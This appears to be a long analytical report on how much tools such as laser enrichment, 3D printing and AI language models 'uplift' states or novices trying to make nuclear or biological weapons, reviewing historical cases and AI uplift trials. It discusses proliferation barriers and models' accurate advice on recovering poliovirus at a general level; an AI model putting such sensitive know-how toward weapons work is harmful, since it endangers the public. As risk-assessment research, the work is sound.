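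Interest revived in September 2025, when Global Laser Enrichment, which now holds the licence to the technology, announced a successful large-scale demonstration. The company has applied to build a plant in Kentucky and hopes to be in commercial operation by 2030. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, still wanted a comprehensive public assessment. CSIS's *SILEX* describes the technology as well beyond the reach of terrorist groups and identifies technically capable states as the greater danger. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, takes a similar view in *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* (2026).

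| | Would lasers make enrichment easier? | Would they make it easier to hide? |
|---|---|---|
| Slakey and Cohen | More than 20 countries had tried, without much success | Yes, because the plant is small and uses little power |
| Snyder | Possibly, since it may take less skill | Possibly, for the same reasons |
| CSIS | Only for states that are already technically advanced | Yes, and the equipment has many civilian uses |
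| NTI | It would still be hard, but the barrier would be lower | Yes, satellite images would be less useful |

Lasers would enable a state to produce material it could not otherwise make only if it could use lasers but not centrifuges. Such a state is hard to name. CSIS gives Iran as an example of a state to worry about, but Iran had 19,000 centrifuges by 2014. NTI names no country. Judging by past attempts, lasers seem to be the harder route, since most countries that tried them failed, while Kemp found many countries that built centrifuges on their own.

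Snyder's finding about skills is the best reason to think such a state might exist. A country with good laser physicists and weak mechanical engineering could conceivably find lasers easier. SILEX also differs from the methods that failed, so those failures are limited evidence about how it would perform. But a preliminary estimate from an idealised model is weak evidence, and NTI expects that many states will still be unable to obtain the lasers themselves.

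### Secrecy as a second kind of uplift

The warnings about lasers could still be justified even if no such state exists. A government may know how to enrich uranium but be unable to do so because other governments would stop it, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981. If a state would certainly be stopped when using a visible enrichment method but would succeed with a hidden one, the hidden method enables it to produce the material, even though its engineers already knew how.

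Let *q* be the chance that a state could build a working plant if nobody interfered, and *d* the chance that others would find the plant and stop it in time. If the two are independent, the state's chance of success is *q*(1 − *d*). A tool can raise that chance by increasing *q* or reducing *d*.

The table gives invented figures for one technically capable state with three options.

| Type of plant | Could build it if left alone | Others would find it and stop it | Chance of success |
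|---|---|---|---|
| Large centrifuge plant | 90% | 95% | 4.5% |
| Small secret centrifuge plant | 90% | 60% | 36% |
| Laser plant | 30% | 50% | 15% |

The laser plant more than triples the state's chance of success compared with the large centrifuge plant, even though it is much harder to build. But it adds nothing compared with the small centrifuge plant, because a sensible government would choose that instead. If lasers became as easy to build as centrifuges, the figure in the last row would rise to 45%, which is 9 percentage points above the best alternative.

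The published comparisons tend to use the first baseline. NTI notes that the laser plant in Snyder's model could be smaller than a basketball court, while commercial centrifuge plants often exceed tens of thousands of square metres. But a government hiding a weapons programme would have no reason to build a commercial plant. Without lasers, it would build something closer to the centrifuge plant Kemp described, which fits in a cafeteria and so might be about the size of a basketball court. Kemp already considers secret centrifuge programmes enormously difficult to detect. Slakey and Cohen also acknowledge this difficulty, citing the centrifuge site near Qom, Iran, but say that a still smaller plant would be even harder to detect.

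A laser plant could also be harder to detect. CSIS points out that inspectors know what centrifuge equipment looks like and which specialised purchases to watch for, whereas many of a laser plant's components have ordinary industrial uses. NTI adds that lasers might produce weapons-grade material sooner, leaving other governments less time to respond after they discover the plant. The size of both advantages depends on details of the SILEX design that are still secret.

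Even an old, inefficient technology can help a state hide its nuclear work. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq was pursuing an enrichment method so much less efficient than the alternatives that, according to the Hudson commentary, nobody had thought to look for it.

Help can also make a programme easier to find. Khan's customers used the same types of part, so Western governments learned what to look for. By 2000 American and British intelligence agencies knew he was shipping equipment to Libya, and in 2003 they tracked a cargo from the factory to a ship that was then intercepted. Discovering the network also exposed parts of the customers' plans. Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges through the network slowed the programmes overall, partly because the technology was hard to absorb and partly because it made them easier to detect.

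North Korea fits that conclusion less well, since it chose a better design from Khan's network and learned to make the parts at home. Montgomery replies that the country's first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's help did not materially bring that test forward. The help probably did allow North Korea to build a larger arsenal later, so a tool can add to the danger even when the actor would have succeeded without it.

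### 3D printing and the choice of baseline

3D printing, or additive manufacturing, builds objects in layers from a digital design. In 2015 Kroenig and Tristan Volpe warned in *3-D Printing the Bomb?* that it could help states make sensitive parts for a nuclear programme while avoiding export controls and detection. A design file is easier to smuggle than a machine, and a state that prints its own parts does not have to order them from a supplier who might report the sale.

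Robert Kelley, who had managed a centrifuge programme at a US weapons laboratory and later served as a director at the IAEA, was much less worried. Kelley (2017), in *Is Three-Dimensional (3D) Printing a Nuclear Proliferation Tool?*, concludes that in most cases printing gives no advantage to a state or a non-state group trying to build a weapon in secret. He does not find the idea of printing a complete bomb credible, and he thinks printing a complete centrifuge would be impossible because printers cannot make the difficult parts well enough. Printing some of the easier parts might save money, but a state able to build the rest of the machine could make those parts by ordinary methods.

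This conclusion depends on comparing the printer with a conventional workshop that can already make the part. A state with good engineers and plenty of time has such a workshop, so the printer adds little. Kroenig and Volpe are concerned with a state that is under export controls and expects foreign governments to be watching what it buys. Without a printer, that state may have to order the part from a supplier, who could refuse the order or report it.

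Kelley makes the second comparison for the rest of the enrichment plant. He says that printing would give a state a substantial advantage in making some of the supporting equipment, because the state could avoid restrictions on buying the finished items and authorities would be less likely to notice large orders for them. He accepts the warning for this equipment but rejects it for the centrifuge, so the disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest.

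Even there, the advantage is limited, because a printer needs suitable raw materials, and governments control exports of many of them too. Kelley therefore recommends that authorities watch sales of specialised metal powders as closely as sales of finished parts, and that companies selling printers look out for unusual requests. Unusual powder orders could then become a warning sign, and the secrecy a printer adds would depend on how quickly the authorities adjusted.

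Montgomery expects such adjustments to keep the overall effect small. Skilled printing takes a good deal of tacit knowledge that the file does not contain, and he knows of no evidence so far that the technology has increased the risk of proliferation. He thinks it is more likely to help advanced nuclear powers improve their arsenals than to help new countries acquire one. Printing the parts would also not help hide the finished plant, because printed centrifuges give off as much heat as conventional ones.

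Printing and lasers may therefore add little to a capable state's ability to produce fissile material, but considerably more to its ability to do so unnoticed. If a team of engineers could build a working plant with or without a printer, a test that measured only whether they succeeded would show no uplift from the printer. To measure how much the printer helped hide the plant, the test would also need people trying to find it.

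## How many people come close to succeeding without help

A tool enables a state, group or individual to build a weapon only if it removes the last barrier they still face. A state that can enrich uranium but cannot hide the plant may be one barrier away from a bomb, so a tool that hides the plant would enable it, but a better enrichment method would not. Someone who lacks both laboratory skill and money will fail even with a perfect tutor, because they will still lack the money.

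The number of people a tool enables to build a weapon depends on how many already have everything except what the tool supplies. Testing the tool's abilities cannot measure this number.

### A chain of seven steps

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera describes building a biological weapon as a chain of steps that must all succeed. If there are seven steps and an unskilled person has a 50% chance at each, the chance of completing all seven is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. Olvera concludes that the overall odds would remain extremely low even with help on some of the steps.

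| | Chance of completing all seven steps | Successes per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% at every step | 0.8% | 78 |
| One step raised to 90% | 1.4% | 141 |
| Every step raised to 60% | 2.8% | 280 |

The overall chance of success stays low in all three rows. Making one step nearly certain multiplies it by only 1.8, and making that step completely certain would only double it. Multiplying the chance at each of the seven steps by 1.2 has a larger effect, raising the overall chance by a factor of about 3.6 (1.2⁷). Olvera expects AI to help mainly with research and planning, because most of the difficult steps are physical work. If so, the second row is the better model. A tutor who slightly improved every step would be closer to the third row, where 97% of people still fail but 202 more in every 10,000 succeed than without help.

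The calculation also assumes that one failure ends the effort. Someone who can try each step three times has an 87.5% chance of completing any given step and a 39% chance of completing all seven. Olvera makes an exception for actors with very substantial resources, and retries are one reason such actors do better. Retrying is harder in secret, partly because nobody can call a technician to repair a machine. Even so, advice on noticing a failure early and starting again could help more than advice on any single step.

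*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) similarly treats information as one part of a longer chain. It judges that the language models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with the internet, and notes that there was not yet a detailed theory, or data, on how better access to information changes the risk across the whole chain.

### People who lack only one thing

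Multiplying the seven chances assumes that people who manage one step are no more likely than anyone else to manage the next. In practice, people who have one of the skills tend to have others. The table shows three invented populations of 10,000 people. In each, half the people can do any given step, and a tool then makes the seventh step easy for everyone.

| Who has which skills | Succeed without the tool | Succeed with it | Enabled |
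|---|---|---|---|
| The seven skills are unrelated | 78 | 156 | 78 |
| The same half can do all seven steps | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Half can do only the first six, and the other half only the seventh | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Testing each step separately would give the same result, 50%, for every step in all three populations, even though the tool enables nobody in the second population and half of the third. The third population is extreme, but a milder version is plausible when the steps require skills from different professions. For example, many laboratory scientists might have most of the skills for production and none for delivery.

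How much a tool adds also depends on which tools came before it. Suppose that seven tools reach the first population one after another, and that each makes one more step easy for everybody. The first tool raises the number of people who can succeed from 78 to 156, the second raises it to about 313, and the seventh raises it from 5,000 to 10,000. The seventh tool adds 64 times as many successes as the first, although the steps they made easy were equally hard. A tool that leaves most people failing can still leave them with one fewer hard step and so increase what the next tool adds, but a trial of the first tool would not detect this effect.

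### Where the bar stands

The opposite simplification is to treat skill as a single quantity and assume that anyone above a certain bar can build the weapon. In this example, the skill of 10 million people follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes adult height fairly well. A standard deviation is a unit of distance from the average, and about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of it. The table shows what happens when a tool lowers the bar by half a standard deviation.

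| The bar falls from | Capable before | Capable after | People added | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3.5 standard deviations | about 320 | about 2,300 | about 2,000 | about 7 |
| 3 to 2.5 standard deviations | about 13,500 | about 62,000 | about 48,500 | about 4.6 |

The first change has the larger ratio, but the second adds about 24 times as many people. For a very difficult weapon, therefore, a tool can produce an alarming ratio while adding a fairly small number of capable people.

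These figures are illustrative. Nobody has used such a scale to measure the skill needed to build a weapon, and laboratory ability is made up of several different skills. People's real skill levels probably also cluster, because universities train many people to roughly the same level. If the skill required fell from just above a typical biology graduate's level to just below it, the number of capable people would rise by far more than it would under a smooth curve. Most of them would never try to hurt anyone, which matters for the later estimate of expected deaths.

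### Who has failed, and what they lacked

There are no direct measurements, so analysts rely on a handful of historical cases. They most often cite Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, which had money, trained staff and a stable base. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, says it operated more like a state than most terrorist groups do. Her comparison appears in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a published discussion of her work.

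The cult's biological programme still failed to produce a weapon. According to the roundtable, Aum, like the secret programmes of Iraq and South Africa, chose people for loyalty over competence, its managers made bad decisions in a climate of fear and violence, and the need for secrecy distorted its organisation. When it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons, it lost some of the practical knowledge its members had built up. A tool that supplied only technical advice would have left most of these problems in place.

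The cult got much further with chemical weapons than with biological ones. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) studied both efforts in *Aum Shinrikyo*, with help from key insiders. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, explained that a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The cult made sarin but never worked out how to disperse it, so delivery may have been the last barrier to a far deadlier chemical attack, whereas the cult still faced several barriers to a biological one.

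Transformer calls the 2001 anthrax letters the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. The FBI concluded that an Army biodefence researcher sent them, though no court has tested that conclusion. If the FBI was right, the sender already had the training, the equipment and access to the organism. Most of his colleagues lacked only the desire to carry out such an attack, which technical tools don't provide.

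### What three physicists could do with a library

The US government has tested what capable people could achieve with only the baseline. In the spring of 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. According to declassified documents quoted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), the aim was to find out whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown number of countries that might follow the existing nuclear powers.

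To keep the test fair, Livermore required the physicists to avoid classified information and to communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression (National Security Archive, 2025). A third physicist joined in 1965, and one of the original two left the following year. Livermore had planned for one year, but the work took three. Afterward, a veteran weapons designer told the remaining two that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

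These graduates had advantages that others might lack, so their result doesn't prove that any small group of graduates could build a bomb. The same designer, James Frank, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. They could also use Livermore's computers and its unclassified library, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. But three years may overstate the time a state would need. The physicists chose the harder of two types of design, partly because it was more interesting, and two reviewers pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results.

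The experiment also stopped at a paper design. The report estimated that facilities to produce the nuclear material would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. The National Security Archive still considers access to that material the most significant barrier to nuclear proliferation. If these physicists had been given a finished design on the first day, they would have saved three years but still had no weapon. The design could be the last barrier for a state that already had the material, but a state with physicists this good could apparently produce one without help.

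### What so few cases can support

At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. Aum's single failed biological programme is compatible with any rate from zero to 97.5%. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied five biological weapons programmes and judged that two, the American and the Soviet, produced weapons. Even if she had drawn the five at random, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

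The weapons programmes that historians know about are not a random sample, because they are the ones that grew large, ended in an attack or left records behind. Archives don't include the lone person who gave up after a month, or the one who needed only one more piece of advice to succeed.

A few cases can disprove a sweeping claim. Aum's failure shows that money and a trained biologist do not guarantee success, and the Livermore design shows that people can produce a credible bomb design without stolen secrets. But a few cases cannot show how many people are held back by only one barrier. Aum may be such a popular example because it leaves that question open. According to *CBRN Annotated Bib*, a survey of writing on these weapons, people who discount the threat cite the cult's difficulties, while others cite the same cult as a warning.

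### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The number of people close to succeeding depends heavily on whether practical skill is a separate barrier from information. If it is, most people who acquire the right information still lack the skill to use it. Otherwise, information may have been the last barrier for many of them.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is the best-known defender of the first view. Her book *Barriers to bioweapons* draws on archives and on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She argues that because living organisms behave unpredictably, bioweapons work depends on specialised knowledge that teams build up over years, and that written protocols capture only part of it. She had argued in a 2012 article that even a programme with the right information and experts can fail for less tangible reasons.

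Her strongest evidence is that large resources produced disappointing results. The Soviet programme started 20 years before the American one, but by the 1960s it had achieved only about as much. It then expanded enormously but failed, in its last two decades, to produce a weapon based on a genetically engineered organism. Both countries suffered delays and repeated failures when they moved work from one site or team to another. She also cites one of the disputed bird flu studies, which took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, and was published as an eight-page article.

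The political scientist Jacques Hymans, who reviewed the book in the 2016 roundtable, admired it but objected that it never clearly defined success. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk, and Hymans thinks it might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the city. Years later, the same programme was still struggling to make what its military considered a proper weapon. He infers that killing large numbers of people may be easier than making a battlefield weapon, which has to act predictably and spare friendly troops.

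Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that she had defined a working weapon, though only in a footnote, as one that causes mass casualties when delivered. The Sverdlovsk leak was an accident with an agent still under development, and in her view an agent alone is not a weapon. Her reply addresses the complaint about the definition, but it does not fully answer Hymans. A terrorist does not need long storage, precise targeting or a general's approval, so an attacker with lower standards would not face some of the barriers that frustrated the superpowers. The history of state programmes may therefore make that attacker look further from success than he is. Her definition also leaves out small attacks, such as the anthrax letters, which killed too few people to meet it easily.

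Montgomery, another reviewer, noted that the Soviet programme had so many problems that its failure is a poor test of what genetic engineering could do in a better programme. Lynn Eden, who introduced the discussion, asked whether the argument would hold for newer gene-editing tools that are much easier to use. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that machines and kits still need skilled users. Her cases cannot settle whether that is true of the newer tools, because the programmes she studied ended before those tools existed.

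In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments have relied too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and may create a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who had no formal expertise but carried out complex chemical syntheses to make the explosive for a 2011 attack. They also review past efforts to document how scientists construct viruses, as evidence that text can convey such work.

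From these cases, Brent and McKelvey derived a list of "elements of success", parts of a technical project that a language model can describe in words. They then questioned three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and report that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They conclude that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. They recommend better benchmarks, though they had warned in a June 2025 preprint that these might already be too late to make a meaningful difference.

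The Norwegian case shows that a motivated amateur can acquire some difficult practical skills alone, which is evidence against treating a lack of formal training as a reliable barrier. But it is weaker evidence than it looks. It concerns chemistry, where even Danzig thought that a trained person could follow a recipe, and it doesn't test Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, which depends on organisms being alive. It was also chosen because the man succeeded, so it cannot show how many people with the same instructions failed.

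The conversations with the models have a different weakness. Brent and McKelvey judged whether the advice was accurate, but the dispute is over whether an inexperienced person could carry it out. Olvera stresses that nearly every laboratory step depends on manual skill, which scientists call "good hands", and that even transferring small amounts of liquid, a routine task, takes practice that no written answer can replace.

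Each side has a good case for some of the steps. Collins's categories suggest that a model can more easily supply tricks that nobody wrote down than habits that experts have never noticed. Brent and McKelvey therefore argue persuasively that tacit knowledge is a smaller barrier than a list of published protocols would suggest. They have not shown that it is small enough for a novice to overcome, and the only convincing way to find out is to watch novices try, as researchers did in the trials described in the next section.

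### Who gains from a published method

Bird flu research had raised the same problem for written information. After the dispute of 2011, the US government paused a wider class of experiments in 2014, known as "gain-of-function" studies, which can make a virus more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading countermeasures. It also commissioned a review of their risks and benefits. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific spent eight months on the review, and its principal investigator presented the results to the government's biosecurity advisers in January 2016. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes the assessment as comparative because it measured the change in risk relative to work on unmodified viruses.

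To judge who would gain from the information, the review's analysts determined whether each modification could be useful for causing harm and whether a method was already public. They then considered which actors were likely to have both the capability and the motivation to use it. This is close to asking who has only one barrier left to overcome. However, Casagrande's summary presents the remaining information risk by virus and type of modification, so it doesn't show how many such actors there were or what they lacked.

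The summary also relies on a baseline in which Gryphon treated the information risk from any already published method as fully realised. On this basis, Gryphon found minimal remaining risk from influenza studies and significant remaining risk from coronavirus studies, although a lack of suitable laboratory models hampered the coronavirus work.

Gryphon's rule is reasonable for deciding whether to publish a second article that repeats the first. It works less well for a tool that helps people use what is already public. Gryphon noted that some of the published influenza methods require skill in molecular biology. The original article may have removed the last barrier for a hostile reader who had that skill. A reader without it could do nothing with the article but might succeed with a tutor who could teach the skill, even though that tutor would add no information risk under the rule.

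## What trials with and without AI help have found

Most uplift trials have asked participants to write plans or answer questions, which is cheap and safe. Only a few have put novices in a laboratory, where researchers can see whether a chatbot makes up for a lack of practical skill.

### Written attack plans

The earliest trials found no clear effect. In RAND's 2024 trial, 45 people in 15 teams planned a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model from summer 2023. Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* gives the p-value for RAND's result as 0.64, so a gap that large would be common even if the model made no difference. That same year, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 undergraduates, and found no statistically significant benefit from GPT-4. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*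 criticises this early work for small samples and limited transparency, and notes that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in most of the studies. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are so old.

In a 2025 Anthropic trial, novices wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, and the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to tighten the model's safeguards. However, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* notes that earlier uplift studies had extremely small samples, such as 8 to 10 people. In a group that size, one unusually good or bad planner can shift the average a lot.

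The 2.53 figure also compares scores, not chances of success. Suppose a plan has ten essential parts, and graders give 10% for each correct part. If people get two parts right without the model and five with it, their score rises 2.5-fold, yet both plans would fail. A much smaller improvement, from nine parts to ten, could turn a failure into a success. Similarly, in Anthropic's later trials, biologists with doctorates worked faster and wrote better virology protocols with Anthropic's models than with only the internet, but every protocol still contained errors that would have made the experiment fail, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

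Amazon ran a much larger planning trial, with 527 participants, and published it in July 2026. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants assigned to the first three needed at least one college course in a related subject but could not have completed a degree in it. Those assigned to nuclear weapons needed no courses in nuclear science and could have taken at most two. Each participant received a scenario for an attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties, along with the life history and motives of an invented attacker. Specialists then rated each stage of the plans without knowing which had been made with the model's help.

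Amazon's researchers counted an uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10%, and only the radiological plans met both conditions. The significance test guards against large gains that arise by luck in a tiny trial, and the 10% minimum excludes gains that a huge trial can detect but that are too small to matter.

The model may still have helped in the other three domains. A real gain of 8% would have failed the test, and so would a larger gain if the ratings varied too much for it to reach statistical significance. By one measure, the model gave expert-level instructions in domains where Amazon did not confirm any uplift, so good instructions did not reliably lead to better plans.

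Amazon also tried to separate help with writing a plan from help with improving one. One group planned for a day with the model, a second planned for a day without it, and a third planned without it and then revised their plans with it on a second day. No group revised its plans without the model, so any improvement on the second day could partly reflect the extra day's work. The comparison of first-day plans doesn't have this problem.

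### Hard questions at a computer

Researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio gave 57 novices difficult computer-based biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten novices, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using several language models and using only the internet. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one coding task under one of these two conditions.

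In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without language models to over 17% with them, roughly three and a half times as high. The paper's headline figure, that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate, is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The 95% interval for this ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the improvement. But the written and multiple-choice results come from just ten people, each of whom answered several sets of questions.

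The Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions, was one of the eight sets of tasks. The novices scored 5.1% without language models and 27.7% with them, which is higher than the expert virologists' average of about 22%. The comparison favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. By May 2026, according to Hindustan Times, the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61% on their own.

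On most of the tests with comparable data, models working alone also did better than the novices who used them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with models scored 25.3%. The novices evidently did not get the full benefit of the models' knowledge. They were also overconfident. When they reported complete confidence, they were right about 45% of the time with a language model and 35% without one.

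The one task on which language models did not help was a long virology design problem. Novices scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. The organisers had given everyone the published paper behind the task, which left less for a model to find. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so the result is weak evidence about virology design.

### Ten beginners at Los Alamos

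*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. All ten could use the internet, and five also had OpenAI's ChatGPT o1.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people in the ChatGPT group and three in the other had completed all three days. A final chemical test found the protein in samples from three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the other.

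An expert also helped anyone in either group who got stuck. This made sense for a pilot meant to find out how to run such a study, but it gave the group without AI a human tutor, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

The most useful findings were about how people went wrong. While designing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, and it often told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The later version mostly avoided this, but its answers were so detailed that reading them slowed people down. The researchers concluded that uplift studies should record where and how AI changes what people do, and that formal tests of statistical significance make little sense for them. Amazon took nearly the opposite view. Detailed observation is better for working out why a model helps or fails, but estimating how much danger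 it adds requires success rates, and ten people are too few to provide them.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The research group Active Site ran a much larger trial, with 153 novices, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). None of the participants had more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences.

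The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no written protocols and no teacher. They had to work out which materials to request from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

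People in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. For the internet group, the organisers blocked chatbots and the AI answers in search engines. They also blocked email and messaging for everyone, so nobody could ask a human expert. Four people in the internet group later admitted they had occasionally used AI, but leaving them out did not change any conclusions.

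Three core tasks, out of five in total, stood in for the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive and growing, joining pieces of DNA into a specified sequence (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

Ignoring sampling error, the limits derived earlier put the enabled share between 0 and 5.2% and the misled share between 1.4% and 6.6%. The enabled share is 0 if all four who succeeded with AI would have succeeded without it, and 5.2% if none of them would have.

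Sampling error makes this much less certain. A rough calculation from these small counts, which is not in the paper, gives a 95% interval for the difference between the groups of about −9 to +6 percentage points. A true gain of 6 points would mean 600 more successes among 10,000 people. The counts are also compatible with a true success rate in the AI group of up to about 13%, so the enabled share could be that high too. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

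The trial was too small because the tasks turned out harder than expected. Its designers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, while subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27% for the two groups. Only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant a success rate of about 12%, and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore good evidence against the very large effect the designers had planned for, but a moderate effect could easily have been missed.

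#### Progress on single tasks

More people succeeded at the individual tasks, so those results are more informative. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers did not adjust the p-values for the number of tasks and subgroups they examined. The people who kept attending may also differ between the groups, so the finding needs to be replicated.

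At face value, the cell culture results imply that between about 14% and 45% of people needed the model to succeed. The share is about 14% if the model misled nobody into failing, and 45% if it misled nearly a third of people. In the second case, the model caused about seven failures for every ten it prevented.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that language models would multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If the chance of success at each of three unrelated tasks were multiplied by 1.42, the chance of completing all three would almost triple. For the core sequence, the estimate was only 1.32, and the range again included a modest harmful effect. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing an inconclusive result, so it deserves less trust than the main comparison,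 which they registered in advance.

People with AI also tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on all but the final step of molecular cloning. This progress could increase how much the next tool adds, or it could matter little if the AI mostly helped people begin tasks they were never going to finish.

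The trial also bears on the dispute over tacit knowledge. Keeping cells alive takes sterile technique and the ability to tell whether they look healthy, which beginners usually learn from a teacher. Yet more than half of the people with only the internet managed it in eight weeks. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Video may convey some of the skills that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks written protocols leave out. If so, video had already made those skills easier to learn before language models arrived, and that effect would not show up as AI uplift in a trial whose baseline includes YouTube.

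### Wrong advice and the misled group

People who used the language models more did no better at cell culture. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

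*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers who work with SecureBio and RAND, reviews the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. It concentrates on the cloning task. Before starting the laboratory work for this task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and the right method for joining them. These choices take no manual skill, so a language model should have been particularly useful.

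According to the notebooks, only 29 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had a plan that could have worked. Of the rest, 27 used a wrong combination of DNA pieces in their last attempt, and four used the wrong method. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the correct materials, but many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct. Because only 12 people completed the task, that count made practical skill seem to be the main obstacle.

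| People in the AI group | Number |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials for cloning | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the people with a workable plan, 41% succeeded, compared with 21% of the 56 people in the original analysis. So manual skill was less of a barrier than it first appeared, and bad planning was more of one. If the other 31 people had also used the right approach and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues describe 41% as an upper figure.

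Many of the 31 people with an unworkable plan might have chosen wrongly with the internet alone, so the AI did not necessarily mislead them. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but analysis of the notebooks later cast doubt on those rates. Fairly counting the people the AI misled would require the same notebook analysis for the internet group, and even that would only set limits on the number.

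Cloning was the only task on which the internet group had the higher final success rate. At face value, this means the models misled more people than they helped succeed. But the difference was not statistically significant, so the transcripts are better evidence of how models can mislead people than of how many people they misled.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hindustan Times that someone who needs a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad. A novice can check some advice by experiment, but each failed experiment takes time, and the novice may blame poor technique when the plan was wrong.

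Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. They expect future trials to find greater uplift. The forecast is reasonable for cloning, where correct advice might have kept many participants from failing, but correct advice about DNA would not by itself help participants produce the virus.

### Why the results differ

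| Trial | People | Task | AI model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 45, in 15 teams | Biological attack plan | Models from 2023 | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | Information for a biological threat | GPT-4 | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Very few | Plan to acquire a biological weapon | Claude Opus 4 | Score 2.53 times as high |
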